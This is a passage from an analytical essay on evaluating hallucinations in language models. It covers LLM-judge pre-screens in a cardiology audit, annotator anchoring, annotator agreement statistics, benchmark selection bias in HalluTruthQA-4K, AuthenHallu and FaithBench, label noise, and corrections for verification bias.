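|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 160 | 59 | 36.9 |
| At least two | 110 | 46 | 41.8 |
| At least three | 75 | 38 | 50.7 |
| All four | 55 | 31 | 56.4 |

If a clinician is going to review the flags anyway, the strictest rule gives her 105 fewer claims to check but misses 28 of the 59 hallucinations. The loosest rule finds all 59, but only because the 59 by definition include only claims that at least one setting flagged, a limit Masimov and colleagues acknowledge.

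### Repeated runs also bring new answers

Three runs found about twice as many hallucinations as one. Under the best setting, a single run caught 24 of the 59 on average, two runs together caught 38, and all three caught 47. Only 6 of the 47 were flagged in every run. Masimov and colleagues attribute this to the models' inconsistency and recommend running the check three times where recall matters. Each check of an answer cost less than two cents.

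GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer in each run, so an error in one answer may be absent from the other two. The low single-run figure therefore does not mean that the judge missed 60% of the errors in the answers it graded. If each of the 59 errors appeared in only one of the three answers and the judge caught them all, recall would still average 33% in a single run and reach 100% across the three runs together.

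Benchmark builders would need a different remedy for each explanation. If the judge is inconsistent, checking the same answer again will recover hallucinations it missed. But if the errors themselves differ from one new answer to the next, more runs only add more answers, and the judge still misses the same share of errors. Rechecking the saved answers several times would distinguish the two explanations, but Masimov and colleagues report no such test.

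### Near misses and invented claims

Most of the 59 confirmed hallucinations are close to the truth. In 25 (42.4%), a number such as a dose or threshold is wrong. Another 14 (23.7%) misstate the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by writing "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered". Eight (13.6%) give the wrong formal grade for a recommendation or its evidence. Six (10.2%) apply a correct statement to the wrong group of patients, and another six cite a part of the guideline for something that part does not contain.

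Masimov and colleagues infer that GPT-5.4 tends to drift from the guideline rather than invent content, but the design makes this hard to establish. The judge flags a claim only if a passage contradicts it. If GPT-5.4 invents a recommendation on a subject that the guidelines do not cover, no passage contradicts it, so the correct verdict is "unverifiable" and the system accepts the claim. Even if the judge flagged such a claim by mistake, the audit would not count it as a true hallucination, because its definition also requires a contradiction.

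A wrong number, by contrast, usually contradicts a correct number in the guideline. The 42.4% therefore describes only the errors this check can find. Without knowing the check's recall for each type of error, we can't convert it into a share of all the errors GPT-5.4 made.

### One hundred accepted claims

To find out what the judge had missed, the clinician reviewed 100 claims that it had marked as supported. She did not see any model's verdict. A second judge had disputed 11 of the claims, and the other 89 were drawn at random from those it had not disputed.

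She found 5 errors, 3 of them among the 11 disputed claims and 2 among the other 89. Disputed claims were much rarer in the larger sample from which these came, so Masimov and colleagues gave them less weight and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. (They write that pooling the two groups without weights would overstate the rate about threefold, but it would give 5%, about 1.6 times as much.)

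The judge accepted 14,274 claims, so a miss rate of 3.2% implies about 452 errors among them, more than the 284 it caught. Both error totals count a claim once for each time the judge checked it.

| Share of accepted claims that are wrong | Errors missed | Errors caught | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (lower limit) | 95 | 284 | 75 |
| 3.2% (estimate) | 452 | 284 | 39 |
| 6.7% (upper limit) | 963 | 284 | 23 |

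The judge's verdicts are still informative, since a flagged claim is about 15 times as likely to be wrong as an accepted one. But most of the errors are probably among the accepted claims, because these greatly outnumber the flagged ones.

The estimate rests on only five errors. Two of them are the same mistake in different answers, which give a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. All five are near misses, like most of the errors the judge caught. The sample contained only claims that the judge had marked as supported. Nobody reviewed a sample of the unverifiable claims, where invented facts would be most likely.

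These missed errors weaken the paper's main conclusion, that the system reduces hallucinated content by roughly an order of magnitude. The paper compares 284 hallucinations flagged at the start with 32 final answers (1.7% of 1,920) that still contained a genuine error. But those 32 include only answers in which the judge was still flagging a claim at the end, and together they contain 49 genuine errors. If rewriting left the 452 accepted errors in place, the total would have fallen from about 736 to about 501, a reduction of roughly a third.

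### Which labels the clinician checked

People audited all 606 flags, as the abstract states, but the clinician did not review them all. Someone the paper does not name first assigned each flag to one of the four classes. The contribution statement credits Baghirli, who works at a German hospital, only with confirming the hallucination labels and error types and with the other clinical reviews.

The first labeller classed 62 of the 160 distinct claims as candidate hallucinations. The clinician confirmed 59 and reclassified 3 as conflicts between sources. Masimov and colleagues report no clinical review of the other 98 claims, which the first labeller had classed as judge errors, conflicts between sources or version mismatches.

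The clinician could therefore remove hallucinations from the list but not add any. Automated pre-screening has the same weakness, but here it arose one stage later, because a person's first label decided what the expert saw. If the first labeller mistook a real hallucination for a judge error, the mistake went uncorrected and the judge's measured precision was too low.

Some evidence suggests this happened. Masimov and colleagues had a second judge examine all 606 flagged claims with the same prompt and passages. Like the first judge, it refuted 113 of the 235 claims that people had labelled as judge errors. If all 113 were real hallucinations, precision would be 65.5% instead of 46.9%. That is an extreme case, because two models that read the same passages can easily make the same mistake. Masimov and colleagues list these 113 claims for re-examination in future work.

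The second judge was GPT-5.4, the model that had written the answers, so this part of the study is self-grading. Given guideline passages, GPT-5.4 refuted 234 of the 284 confirmed hallucinations (82.4%). Another model had already flagged all 284, so this figure does not measure GPT-5.4's recall on its own errors in general. Keeping only the flags that both judges supported would raise precision to 61.1% but discard 50 of the 284 confirmed hallucinations.

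### What kappa does and does not establish

Masimov and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.505 for agreement between the two models, not between clinicians. Kappa corrects for chance agreement using the same formula as Goel and colleagues' similarity measure.

The two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4, gave verdicts on the 606 flagged claims and 300 that GPT-4.1-mini had marked as supported. They agreed on 672 of these 906 claims, or 74.2%. GPT-4.1-mini refuted 66.9% of the claims and GPT-5.4 refuted 43.5%, so by chance they would both refute 29.1% and both accept 18.7%, for a total chance agreement of 47.8%. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.742 − 0.478) / (1 − 0.478) = 0.505.

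Correcting for chance matters because flagged claims are rare outside this sample. If GPT-5.4 had judged all the claims and behaved as it did on the 906, the two judges would have agreed on 95% of them, mostly because both accept nearly every claim. Kappa would have been about 0.48, slightly lower than before.

Kappa measures how consistently two raters labeled the same items, not whether their labels are right. If 30 of 100 answers contain hallucinations and two annotators miss the same 10 but label everything else correctly, their kappa is 1 and their recall is 67%. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education. Annotators who count students as engaged only when they raise their hands will agree closely, but they will all overlook the students who follow quietly.

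The difficulty of the task also affects kappa. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators labelled answers from 17 models and reached a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for each model. They had verified answers and supporting evidence, so they often only had to compare two texts. Such a high kappa is good evidence that the instructions were clear, but if a verified answer were wrong, both annotators would probably make the same mistake.

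The cardiology study has no kappa between human raters because one clinician made every expert judgement, which Masimov and colleagues list as a limitation. The clinician may have been right about all 59 confirmed hallucinations and the 5 errors in the blind review, but a second clinician would have to label the same claims independently to show how much these judgements depend on individual opinion.

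### Labels made after seeing a model's suggestion

Agreement between annotators also rises when they all see the same suggestion, whether or not it is right. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A flag is such a suggestion, because it shows the expert that a model marked the claim as wrong.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 paid online workers. The main test used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination. The workers chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for people who influenced a decision about vaccines. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels and could accept or reject them.

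Experts also anchor on suggested labels. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to assign topics to interview transcripts about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's topics already marked.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's findings from the start. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings, and could then revise it.

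| Measure | Person judges unaided or first | Suggestion visible from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues: GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Schroeder and colleagues: GPT-4's F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Choi and colleagues: GPT-4's precision | 44.0% | 71.4% |
| Choi and colleagues: GPT-4's recall | 57.7% | 79.5% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: AI-flagged findings that radiologists reported | 65% | 71% |

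In the two labelling studies, GPT-4's suggestions were the same in both columns. Its measured accuracy rose because the human labels used to score it had moved closer to its own. Schroeder and colleagues also found that the distribution of labels changed. The label "Basing decisions on data" went to 4 of the 200 excerpts when people worked unaided and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as text.

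Workers also agreed more with each other. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share of those labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect. The suggestions did not save the workers time, although Choi and colleagues found that their experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions.

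Neither labelling study shows that the suggestions made the labels worse, because the tasks have no independent right answer. Some suggestions may have reminded people of a label they had overlooked. Choi and colleagues' sample is also small, and the effect was uneven. The kappa between expert and model rose by more than 40 points on a 100-point scale for two of their four transcripts, and by about 10 for the other two.

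The X-ray study is closer to checking for hallucinations because it had reference diagnoses, taken from the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. Its effect is also much smaller. Overall accuracy was 91% when the AI's findings were visible from the start and 90% when the radiologists judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, radiologists who saw the AI's findings first were more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Agreement among the radiologists (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.55 with the AI visible from the start and 0.49 otherwise, so the anchored group would look clearly better if judged by kappa alone.

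Anchoring on the model's flags would mainly lead experts to let false positives through. In the first section's hypothetical example, the pre-screen flags 1,600 answers, of which 320 are sound. If experts wrongly confirm a quarter of those 320 because a model flagged them, 80 sound answers enter the benchmark as hallucinations. These errors also raise the pre-screen's measured precision from 80% to 85%, making it look more accurate than it is.

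People rejected more than half of the flags in the cardiology audit, so anchoring did not overwhelm their judgment. Masimov and colleagues say the stored verdicts, passages and explanations made such a large audit feasible, which suggests that the first labeller had access to them. They do not say whether the clinician saw the proposed label when she confirmed 59 of the 62 candidates. *ROBoto2* (2025), a project in which experts correct a model's assessments of clinical trials, has the same uncertainty. Its makers can count the changes the experts made, but cannot rule out that seeing the model's output influenced the assessments the experts left unchanged.

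### What to show the expert

A model's explanation of its verdict is a poor substitute for the evidence experts need to check a claim. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and some had an explanation from a model told to justify the answer. Those with the explanation were less likely to notice errors. Those with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, and faster.

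Other experiments had similar results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made their 308 participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that people did worse than chance when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people checking an AI system's verdicts consulted the evidence less often when they also had a written explanation. These studies did not test domain experts, who may be harder to mislead. In a pre-screen, the explanation gives reasons for thinking the answer is wrong, so it would push experts towards confirming false flags.

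In the cardiology study, the judge flagged different claims depending on which passages the search returned. An expert who reads only those passages may miss the same evidence as the judge. Irons and colleagues also found signs that the full text works better for complex answers. It seems sensible to show experts the passages and link to the complete guideline section.

An expert should therefore see the question, the whole answer with the claim marked, the criterion to apply, and the source. The model's verdict, confidence and explanation should stay hidden until the expert has recorded a judgement. The radiologists who judged first took no more time than the others. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels speaker attributes in several languages, follows the same order. Its later comparison found that the model had sometimes caught cases that people had missed, so revealing the model's output afterwards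 can be useful.

Revealing the verdict afterwards may change little, though, since those radiologists revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. Sending disagreements to a second expert who has seen neither verdict is probably more effective than asking the first to reconsider. The cardiology review suggests that disagreement is a good guide to errors, since 27% of the accepted claims that the second judge disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the others.

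If a second model helps find these disagreements, it should also work blind. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that LLM judges shown an earlier wrong label changed about 10% of their correct verdicts to match it. Warning the judges to disregard the label did not reduce the overall effect.

Experts who know that they receive only flagged answers can infer the verdict even when it is hidden. A builder can avoid this by mixing in randomly chosen accepted answers, as well as any flagged answers that a first labeller has rejected, without marking which are which. Under this design, the clinician in the cardiology study would have received all 160 distinct flagged claims instead of 62, mixed in random order with the 100 accepted claims she reviewed anyway, and without the proposed labels.

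## Which answers reach the annotators: HalluTruthQA-4K, AuthenHallu and FaithBench

Blind review protects the labels but doesn't affect which answers reach a reviewer. Three human-labelled benchmarks differ in how their answers were chosen. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled every answer that one model gave to 4,000 Arabic questions. For AuthenHallu, the set of 800 query-response pairs mentioned in the first section, Ren and colleagues picked typical conversations between people and chatbots. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled summaries on which automated detectors had disagreed. The figures for FaithBench come from a later version (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has 750 summaries instead of 660.

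| | HalluTruthQA-4K | AuthenHallu | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled | 4,000 | 800 | 750 |
| Source | One model, questions by experts | Real conversations from 2023 | Ten models, 75 passages |
| Automated filter before labelling | None described | Language, length, safety and topic | Disagreement among five detectors |
| Annotators | Four subject experts, two reviewers | Three computing graduates | Eleven, mostly specialists in hallucination detection |
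| Reported agreement | 0.92 (Cohen's kappa) | 0.59 (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.75 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| Answers with a hallucination | 44.7% | 31.4% | 66.8% |

The rates in the last row do not show which models hallucinate more, because the questions, definitions and selection rules all differ.

### Equal numbers per subject

For HalluTruthQA-4K, experts wrote 1,000 questions on each of four subjects: Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. They checked the reference answers against books and other sources, and revised or removed ambiguous questions. Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a model built mainly for Arabic, then answered each question once. An answer counts as a hallucination if any claim in it is false, invented, unsupported or misleading, even if the main answer is right.

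Bekhouche and colleagues describe no automated check between answering and labelling. Errors that Fanar would repeat every time therefore stay in the set, whereas HaluEval's consistency screen would have dropped most of them. The set's questions also weren't selected for making models fail, unlike those in HalluScore, which *Halluscoring 2026* uses alongside it and which kept questions that consistently triggered hallucinations.

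The overall rate still depends on how many questions the builders included from each subject. If a share wₖ of the questions belongs to subject k, and the model hallucinates on a share hₖ of that subject's questions, the overall rate is the sum of wₖhₖ over all subjects. The model's hallucination rates are 49.7% for Islamic knowledge, 47.5% for geography, 46.4% for science and 35.3% for history. The subjects have equal numbers of questions, so each has a weight of 25% and the overall rate is 44.7%. If 70% of the questions had been about history and 10% about each other subject, the same model's overall rate would have been 39.1%.

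Equal numbers per subject make sense for comparing subjects, because each rate has a similar margin of error, about three points either way. But the overall figure applies only to an equal mix of subjects, which may not resemble what people ask an Arabic chatbot.

The length of the questions could matter even more than the subject. Fanar hallucinated on 39.0% of the questions with six to ten words and on 77.7% of those with more than 20. Only 188 questions were that long, and they may have been harder for other reasons. Even so, the hallucination rate might have been much higher if the experts had preferred longer questions on the same subjects.

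The mix of subjects also affects which kinds of errors appear. Annotators marked 2,419 separate errors in the 1,789 hallucinated answers. About 59% contradict a fact, 27% rest on wrong or missing evidence, such as a citation of the wrong Qur'anic verse, and 11% are inventions. Evidence errors make up 61% of the errors on Islamic knowledge but less than 15% of those on the other three subjects combined. In science, 93% of the errors are factual contradictions. The kinds of mistakes Fanar makes are therefore best examined separately for each subject.

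The kappa of 0.92 is weaker evidence of reliable labels than it seems, because the annotations were not independent. One expert labelled each subject, and two research assistants who had not taken part then reviewed the finished records, including the labels, marked errors and explanations. Seeing the expert's work could have raised their agreement with it. In the Helsinki study, where the second annotator worked independently, the kappa was 0.808.

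Self-grading can also occur later, when researchers test detectors. Two teams in *Halluscoring 2026* fine-tuned Fanar-1-9B-Instruct to find hallucinations in answers the same model had written. People assigned the labels, so this does not damage the benchmark, and a tuned model that misses its own errors gets a lower score.

### Typical conversations

Ren and colleagues started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million conversations from April to August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two queries and two responses, and removed duplicates, conversations with very short or long queries, those with redacted details such as names, and those that OpenAI's moderation system had marked as harmful. About 48,000 conversations remained.

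A program then grouped the queries into clusters by meaning. GPT-4o named each cluster from its most characteristic words, and the team dropped clusters about stories or code because such responses are hard to judge objectively. They selected 400 of the remaining 25,600 conversations, drawing from each cluster in proportion to its size and choosing the conversations closest to its centre.

None of AuthenHallu's automated filters tested whether a response was true, so its 31.4% hallucination rate is a better guide to ordinary use than a rate from a set screened for errors. The filters could still have raised or lowered the rate, because they removed stories and code, which made up nearly half of the 48,000 conversations. If 10% of those responses contained hallucinations, the rate for all 48,000 would be about 21%, and if 60% did, it would be about 45%.

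Removing redacted conversations probably excluded many questions about named people. Taking the conversations nearest to each cluster's centre also favours typical requests over unusual ones. A random draw from each cluster would have kept the same balance of topics and given unusual requests a chance of being selected. The balance of topics matters because the hallucination rate was 60% for mathematics and for dates and times, but 42% for questions about AI models.

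The definition of hallucination also raises the rate. Of the 251 hallucinations, 157 conflict with facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with the rest of the conversation. In one conflict with the request, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead, which doesn't answer the question but is not necessarily false. Counting only conflicts with facts would lower the rate from 31.4% to 19.6%.

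Three annotators independently labelled the same 200 conversations, with a kappa of 0.591. One of them then labelled the other 200 alone. Half of the labels therefore depend on one person's judgement in a task where trained people often disagreed. Agreement was also limited in TRIVIA+, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46 on the answers that three people labelled.

### Summaries on which detectors disagreed

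FaithBench tests whether a summary stays faithful to a passage. One passage mentions a song by the duo Disclosure and a James Taylor album, both called "Hourglass", and GPT-4o's summary put the song on the album. The summaries come from a public leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that makes one of the detectors.

Five detectors had judged the summaries: Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Bao and colleagues counted a summary as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. Each passage had ten summaries, written by different models, and they ranked the passages by how many of the ten were challenging. They kept the top 115 passages, each with at least seven challenging summaries. Removing passages that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of sport left 75.

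Bao and colleagues did this because annotators are expensive, and they argue that there is little to gain from having people label obvious hallucinations that software already detects reliably. That is a sensible use of annotators' time for a benchmark meant to improve detectors.

Two or three people labelled each summary and sorted any suspect text into one of three categories. An "unwanted" hallucination is clear and unacceptable. A "benign" one is absent from the source passage but supported by common knowledge, for example when a summary adds Joe Biden's first name. A "questionable" one is open to dispute, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes. When each summary is classed by its worst label, 56.5% are unwanted, 10.3% questionable, 9.9% benign and 23.3% fully consistent with the passage. The 66.8% in the table combines the unwanted and questionable summaries.

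Annotator agreement was 0.749 for the clearest categories alone, consistent and unwanted, and 0.582 with questionable cases included. Both figures follow a second round in which annotators discussed their disagreements. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0, so the final figures do not show how well annotators agree when they work alone.

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo were also among the ten models that wrote summaries, so the screen involved some self-grading. This could influence which passages were included, but people assigned the labels and all ten models summarized the same passages. The models' ranking roughly matches the one on Vectara's leaderboard.

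### Why disputed samples lower the scores

When five detectors disagree about a yes-or-no question, at least one must be wrong, so their average accuracy on a disputed sample cannot exceed 80%, however good they are in general.

The hypothetical set of 10,000 answers in the first section illustrates the size of the effect. If five detectors had the same error rates as that example's pre-screen and erred independently, they would disagree on 2,803 of the answers.

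| Invented example | All 10,000 answers | The 2,803 disputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a hallucination | 20% | 47% |
| Numbers, names, misconceptions among the hallucinations | 40%, 40%, 20% | 25%, 55%, 20% |
| Balanced accuracy of a detector on the panel | 80% | 67% |
| Balanced accuracy of an equally good outside detector | 80% | 78% |

Annotators have far fewer answers to read, and almost half of those answers contain hallucinations. But each detector on the panel loses 13 points, while an equally able detector outside the panel loses about two. A new detector would therefore seem to beat the panel's detectors by more than ten points without being any better. Selecting questions because a model failed them puts that model at a similar disadvantage.

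The selection also omits two groups of hallucinations. All five detectors catch 535 of the 2,000, which are the obvious cases that the builder means to skip. All five miss another 139, of which 131 are misconceptions. The builder loses these unintentionally, because the selection skips answers on which all five detectors agree, even when they are all wrong.

For an error that each detector catches with probability p, the chance of a dispute is

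1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

The chance that the detectors disagree is 94% at p = 0.5, 41% at p = 0.9 and 23% at p = 0.05. Selecting for disagreement therefore favors errors of middling difficulty, which is why the share of wrong names grows so much in the table. Misconceptions keep their share in this example only because at least one detector usually catches them. If detectors tend to miss the same errors, as the studies of correlated mistakes suggest, more of the hardest hallucinations will drop out.

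On FaithBench, the four detectors used for selection had a balanced accuracy between 51% and 56%, where guessing gives 50%. RAGAS, an outside method that breaks a summary into claims and checks them with GPT-4o, scored highest at 62.3%. Several other outside detectors did no better than those four. The disputed summaries therefore seem to be hard for detectors in general, and the low scores are not solely an arithmetic result of how the summaries were selected. Bao and colleagues report no scores on a labelled random sample of the leaderboard's summaries, so it is unknown how much selection lowered the scores.

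FaithBench warns that its rankings of models and detectors hold only for challenging samples. Selecting samples by disagreement is fairer to the five detectors used for selection than that warning implies. When all five give the same verdict, they are all right or all wrong, so dropping that sample changes their error counts equally. A set of every disputed sample would preserve the differences between those counts. FaithBench comes close to this, but it selects whole groups of summaries rather than individual ones. Selection by disagreement is still unfair to a new detector, which gets no credit for catching what all five miss.

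For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70% of mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector accepted as consistent. Any of these nine detectors would be a poor pre-screen for summaries like FaithBench's.

### Random label errors and concentrated ones

Hard samples are also more likely to be mislabeled, because people disagree about them more often. Chen and colleagues tested how mislabeling affects detector scores on TRIVIA+ by scoring the same detectors against the final human labels and then against altered versions with about 15% of the labels wrong.

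One version flips labels at random. A second replaces the final labels with those of annotators who disagreed with the majority, one whole annotator at a time. A third replaces them with individual dissenting labels drawn at random. The second and third versions concentrate the errors on answers that people found hard or ambiguous. A fourth uses a model's labels, about 25% of which were wrong.

The table shows results for three detectors, all based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. One uses a plain prompt, one adds worked examples, and one uses a prompt that another tool rewrote.

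| Accuracy (%) measured on | Plain prompt | With examples | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 74.9 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| Labels of dissenting annotators, 15% wrong | 72.4 | 71.6 | 69.9 |
| Individual dissenting labels, 15% wrong | 70.7 | 68.4 | 67.0 |
| Random flips, 15% wrong | 66.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| A model's labels, about 25% wrong | – | 93.0 | 91.3 |

Random flips lower the scores most. A wrong label costs the detector a point if its verdict was right and gives it an undeserved point if its verdict was wrong. Let a be the detector's true accuracy, e the share of wrong labels, and q the share of those wrong labels that fall on answers the detector also got wrong. The measured accuracy is then

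a + e(2q − 1)

With random flips, q is the detector's error rate. For the plain prompt that is 25.1%, so the formula gives 67.4%, close to the measured 66.4%. For the labels of dissenting annotators, the q implied by the table is 42%. The detector tended to err on the same answers as the annotators, so more of the undeserved losses and gains cancelled out. Chen and colleagues offer the same explanation.

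At q = 50%, the errors cancel completely and the score looks correct, even though many labels are wrong. Above 50%, wrong labels raise the score. The detector with examples has a q of about 88% on the model's labels, so it received credit for repeating most of the labelling model's mistakes. A lower error rate would not necessarily make such labels safe, because the direction of the bias depends on who or what made the mistakes.

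The inflation also differs between detectors. The model's labels raised the F1 score of the detector with examples by 24 points, but raised that of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B by less than five, from 0.663 to 0.708. The gap between the two widened from three points to 22 because Mistral made different mistakes.

Wrong labels in the training data had a smaller effect. Mistral's F1 score on the human labels fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the version. The introduction to the TRIVIA+ paper claims that concentrated errors, unlike random ones, significantly hinder detection, but the paper's training experiment found no significant difference between the two.

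### Robust calibration and an unreliable answer key

A detector can be robust to wrong labels at one stage and still get a misleading score at another. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) built a detector from token entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty by how widely it spreads probability over possible next words or word fragments.

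They first collect calibration answers, ideally ones labelled as sound, and calculate F₀(x), the share of their tokens with an entropy of at most x. A new answer then gets the score

√(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

A high score suggests a hallucination. Villani and colleagues report that the detector kept its performance even with 50% hallucinated tokens mixed into the calibration data and degraded gradually with noisy labels.

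This robustness is unsurprising because the detector hardly needs calibration labels. A version that uses all the calibration answers, sound or not, performed almost identically. On Llama-3-8B's answers, the two versions' AUROC scores differed by at most 0.002 on any of the eight datasets. F₀ never falls as entropy rises, so errors in the calibration data can change the curve's shape but not its direction. If the score used only the mean entropy, changing the curve could not reverse the order of any two answers. Because the score uses two measures, changing the curve can affect only their relative weight.

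Test labels determine which of the detector's verdicts count as right. GPT-4.1-nano, acting as judge, produced the labels behind the published AUROC scores. It was also one of the ten models that generated answers, so it graded its own answers in eight of the 80 combinations of model and dataset.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers contain hallucinations, and the model was uncertain in 200 of those and confident in the other 100. An entropy detector flags exactly the 200 uncertain ones, so its true recall is 67%. If a judge wrongly accepts 100 of the 300 at random, the detector's measured recall stays at about 67%, but about 67 of its correct flags count as false positives. If the judge instead accepts the 100 confident hallucinations, perhaps because it makes the same errors, the detector's measured recall and precision are both 100%.

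The judge makes 100 mistakes in each case, and a test with random errors in the calibration labels would reveal neither. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate confident hallucinations, such as those from a model trained on incorrect data, from sound answers. A judge that had learned the same errors would remove those failures from the detector's score.

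## Estimating the hallucinations that the screen missed

A builder can estimate how many hallucinations the screen missed by checking a random sample of the unflagged answers. In the invented set of 10,000 answers, experts confirmed 1,280 hallucinations among the 1,600 flagged answers. Nobody read the other 8,400, which contain 720 more.

### Reading 400 of the unflagged answers

Suppose experts read 400 of the 8,400 unflagged answers, chosen at random. About 8.6% of the unflagged answers contain a hallucination, so the experts can expect to find about 34. Each answer in the sample represents 8,400 / 400 = 21 unflagged answers, which gives an estimate of about 720 missed hallucinations.

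A real sample will contain somewhat more or fewer. If N is the number of unflagged answers, n the number that experts read, and m the share of those with a hallucination, the standard error of the estimated total is

N × √(m(1 − m) / n) = 8,400 × √(0.0857 × 0.9143 / 400) ≈ 118

The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed hallucinations extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 490 to 950. Adding the 1,280 confirmed hallucinations puts the prevalence between 17.7% and 22.3% and the screen's recall between 57% and 72%. These ranges are wide, but they rule out the 12.8% prevalence estimated from the flagged answers alone. Halving the standard error would take four times as many checks.

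Such a sample would have helped HaluEval, which left 47,000 queries unlabelled. If 2% of those queries drew hallucinated answers, a sample of 400 would have contained about 8 such answers, compared with about 40 if the rate were 10%. A few days of labelling could have distinguished the two cases.

### Weighting each answer by its chance of selection

The sample also shows which kinds of error the screen misses. To combine the sample with the flagged answers, the builder uses inverse-probability weighting, which weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of reaching an expert. Experts read every flagged answer, so those have a weight of 1. An unflagged answer had a 1 in 21 chance, so each one in the sample has a weight of 21. The sample in the table is close to what a builder could expect.

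| Type of error | Confirmed among flagged (weight 1) | Found in the sample (weight 21) | Estimated total | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 720 | 4 | 804 | 40% |
| Wrong name | 480 | 15 | 795 | 40% |
| Common misconception | 80 | 15 | 395 | 20% |
| All | 1,280 | 34 | 1,994 | 100% |

The estimated shares match the true ones. Without the sample, misconceptions would make up only 6%.

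The same weights can correct a detector test. On the released set, detector A from the first section scored 13 points higher than the equally good detector B. If the builder adds the 34 sampled hallucinations and counts each one 21 times, A scores 64.2% and B scores 64.0%. The pre-screen drops from a perfect score to 64%. The weighting adds noise, because a single sampled answer now moves a detector's score by about one point.

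Weighting works only if every answer had a known chance of selection greater than zero. If experts browse the unflagged answers and pick out the odd-looking ones, nobody knows those chances. If the builder leaves out a whole group, such as very long answers, no weight can make up for it.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem when they follow up mainly the patients who test positive. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the definitive test may be too expensive or invasive to give to everyone. This causes verification bias, which usually makes a test's recall (called sensitivity in medicine) look too high. In the invented pile, a builder who counted only the answers that experts had read would calculate a recall of 97% (1,280 of 1,314 hallucinations flagged) instead of 64%.

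Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. At the same rates, about 67 of all 100 patients with an abnormal scan and 50 of all 400 with a normal one would have cancer, so the corrected recall is 67 of 117, or 57%.

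This is the Begg and Greenes correction. In the terms of a pre-screen, let F and U be the numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, P the share of the checked flagged answers that are hallucinations, and m the same share for the checked unflagged ones. Then

recall = F × P / (F × P + U × m)

For the invented pile, this is 1,280 / (1,280 + 720) = 64%. The calculation is the same as weighting each answer by its chance of selection, which depends only on the screen's verdict.

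That dependence is also the method's main assumption. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the shares P and m are unbiased if only the test result decides who gets the definitive test, but not if other information about the patient also affects that decision. For example, if experts chose 400 unflagged answers that looked suspicious, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a hallucination, they would find hallucinations in about 17% of them. The builder would then estimate roughly 1,400 missed hallucinations instead of 720 and put recall below 50%.

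The correction is also unstable when experts find very few missed errors. Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers found in the 40 biopsies after a normal scan:

| Cancers found after a normal scan | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected recall | 57% | 63% | 69% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

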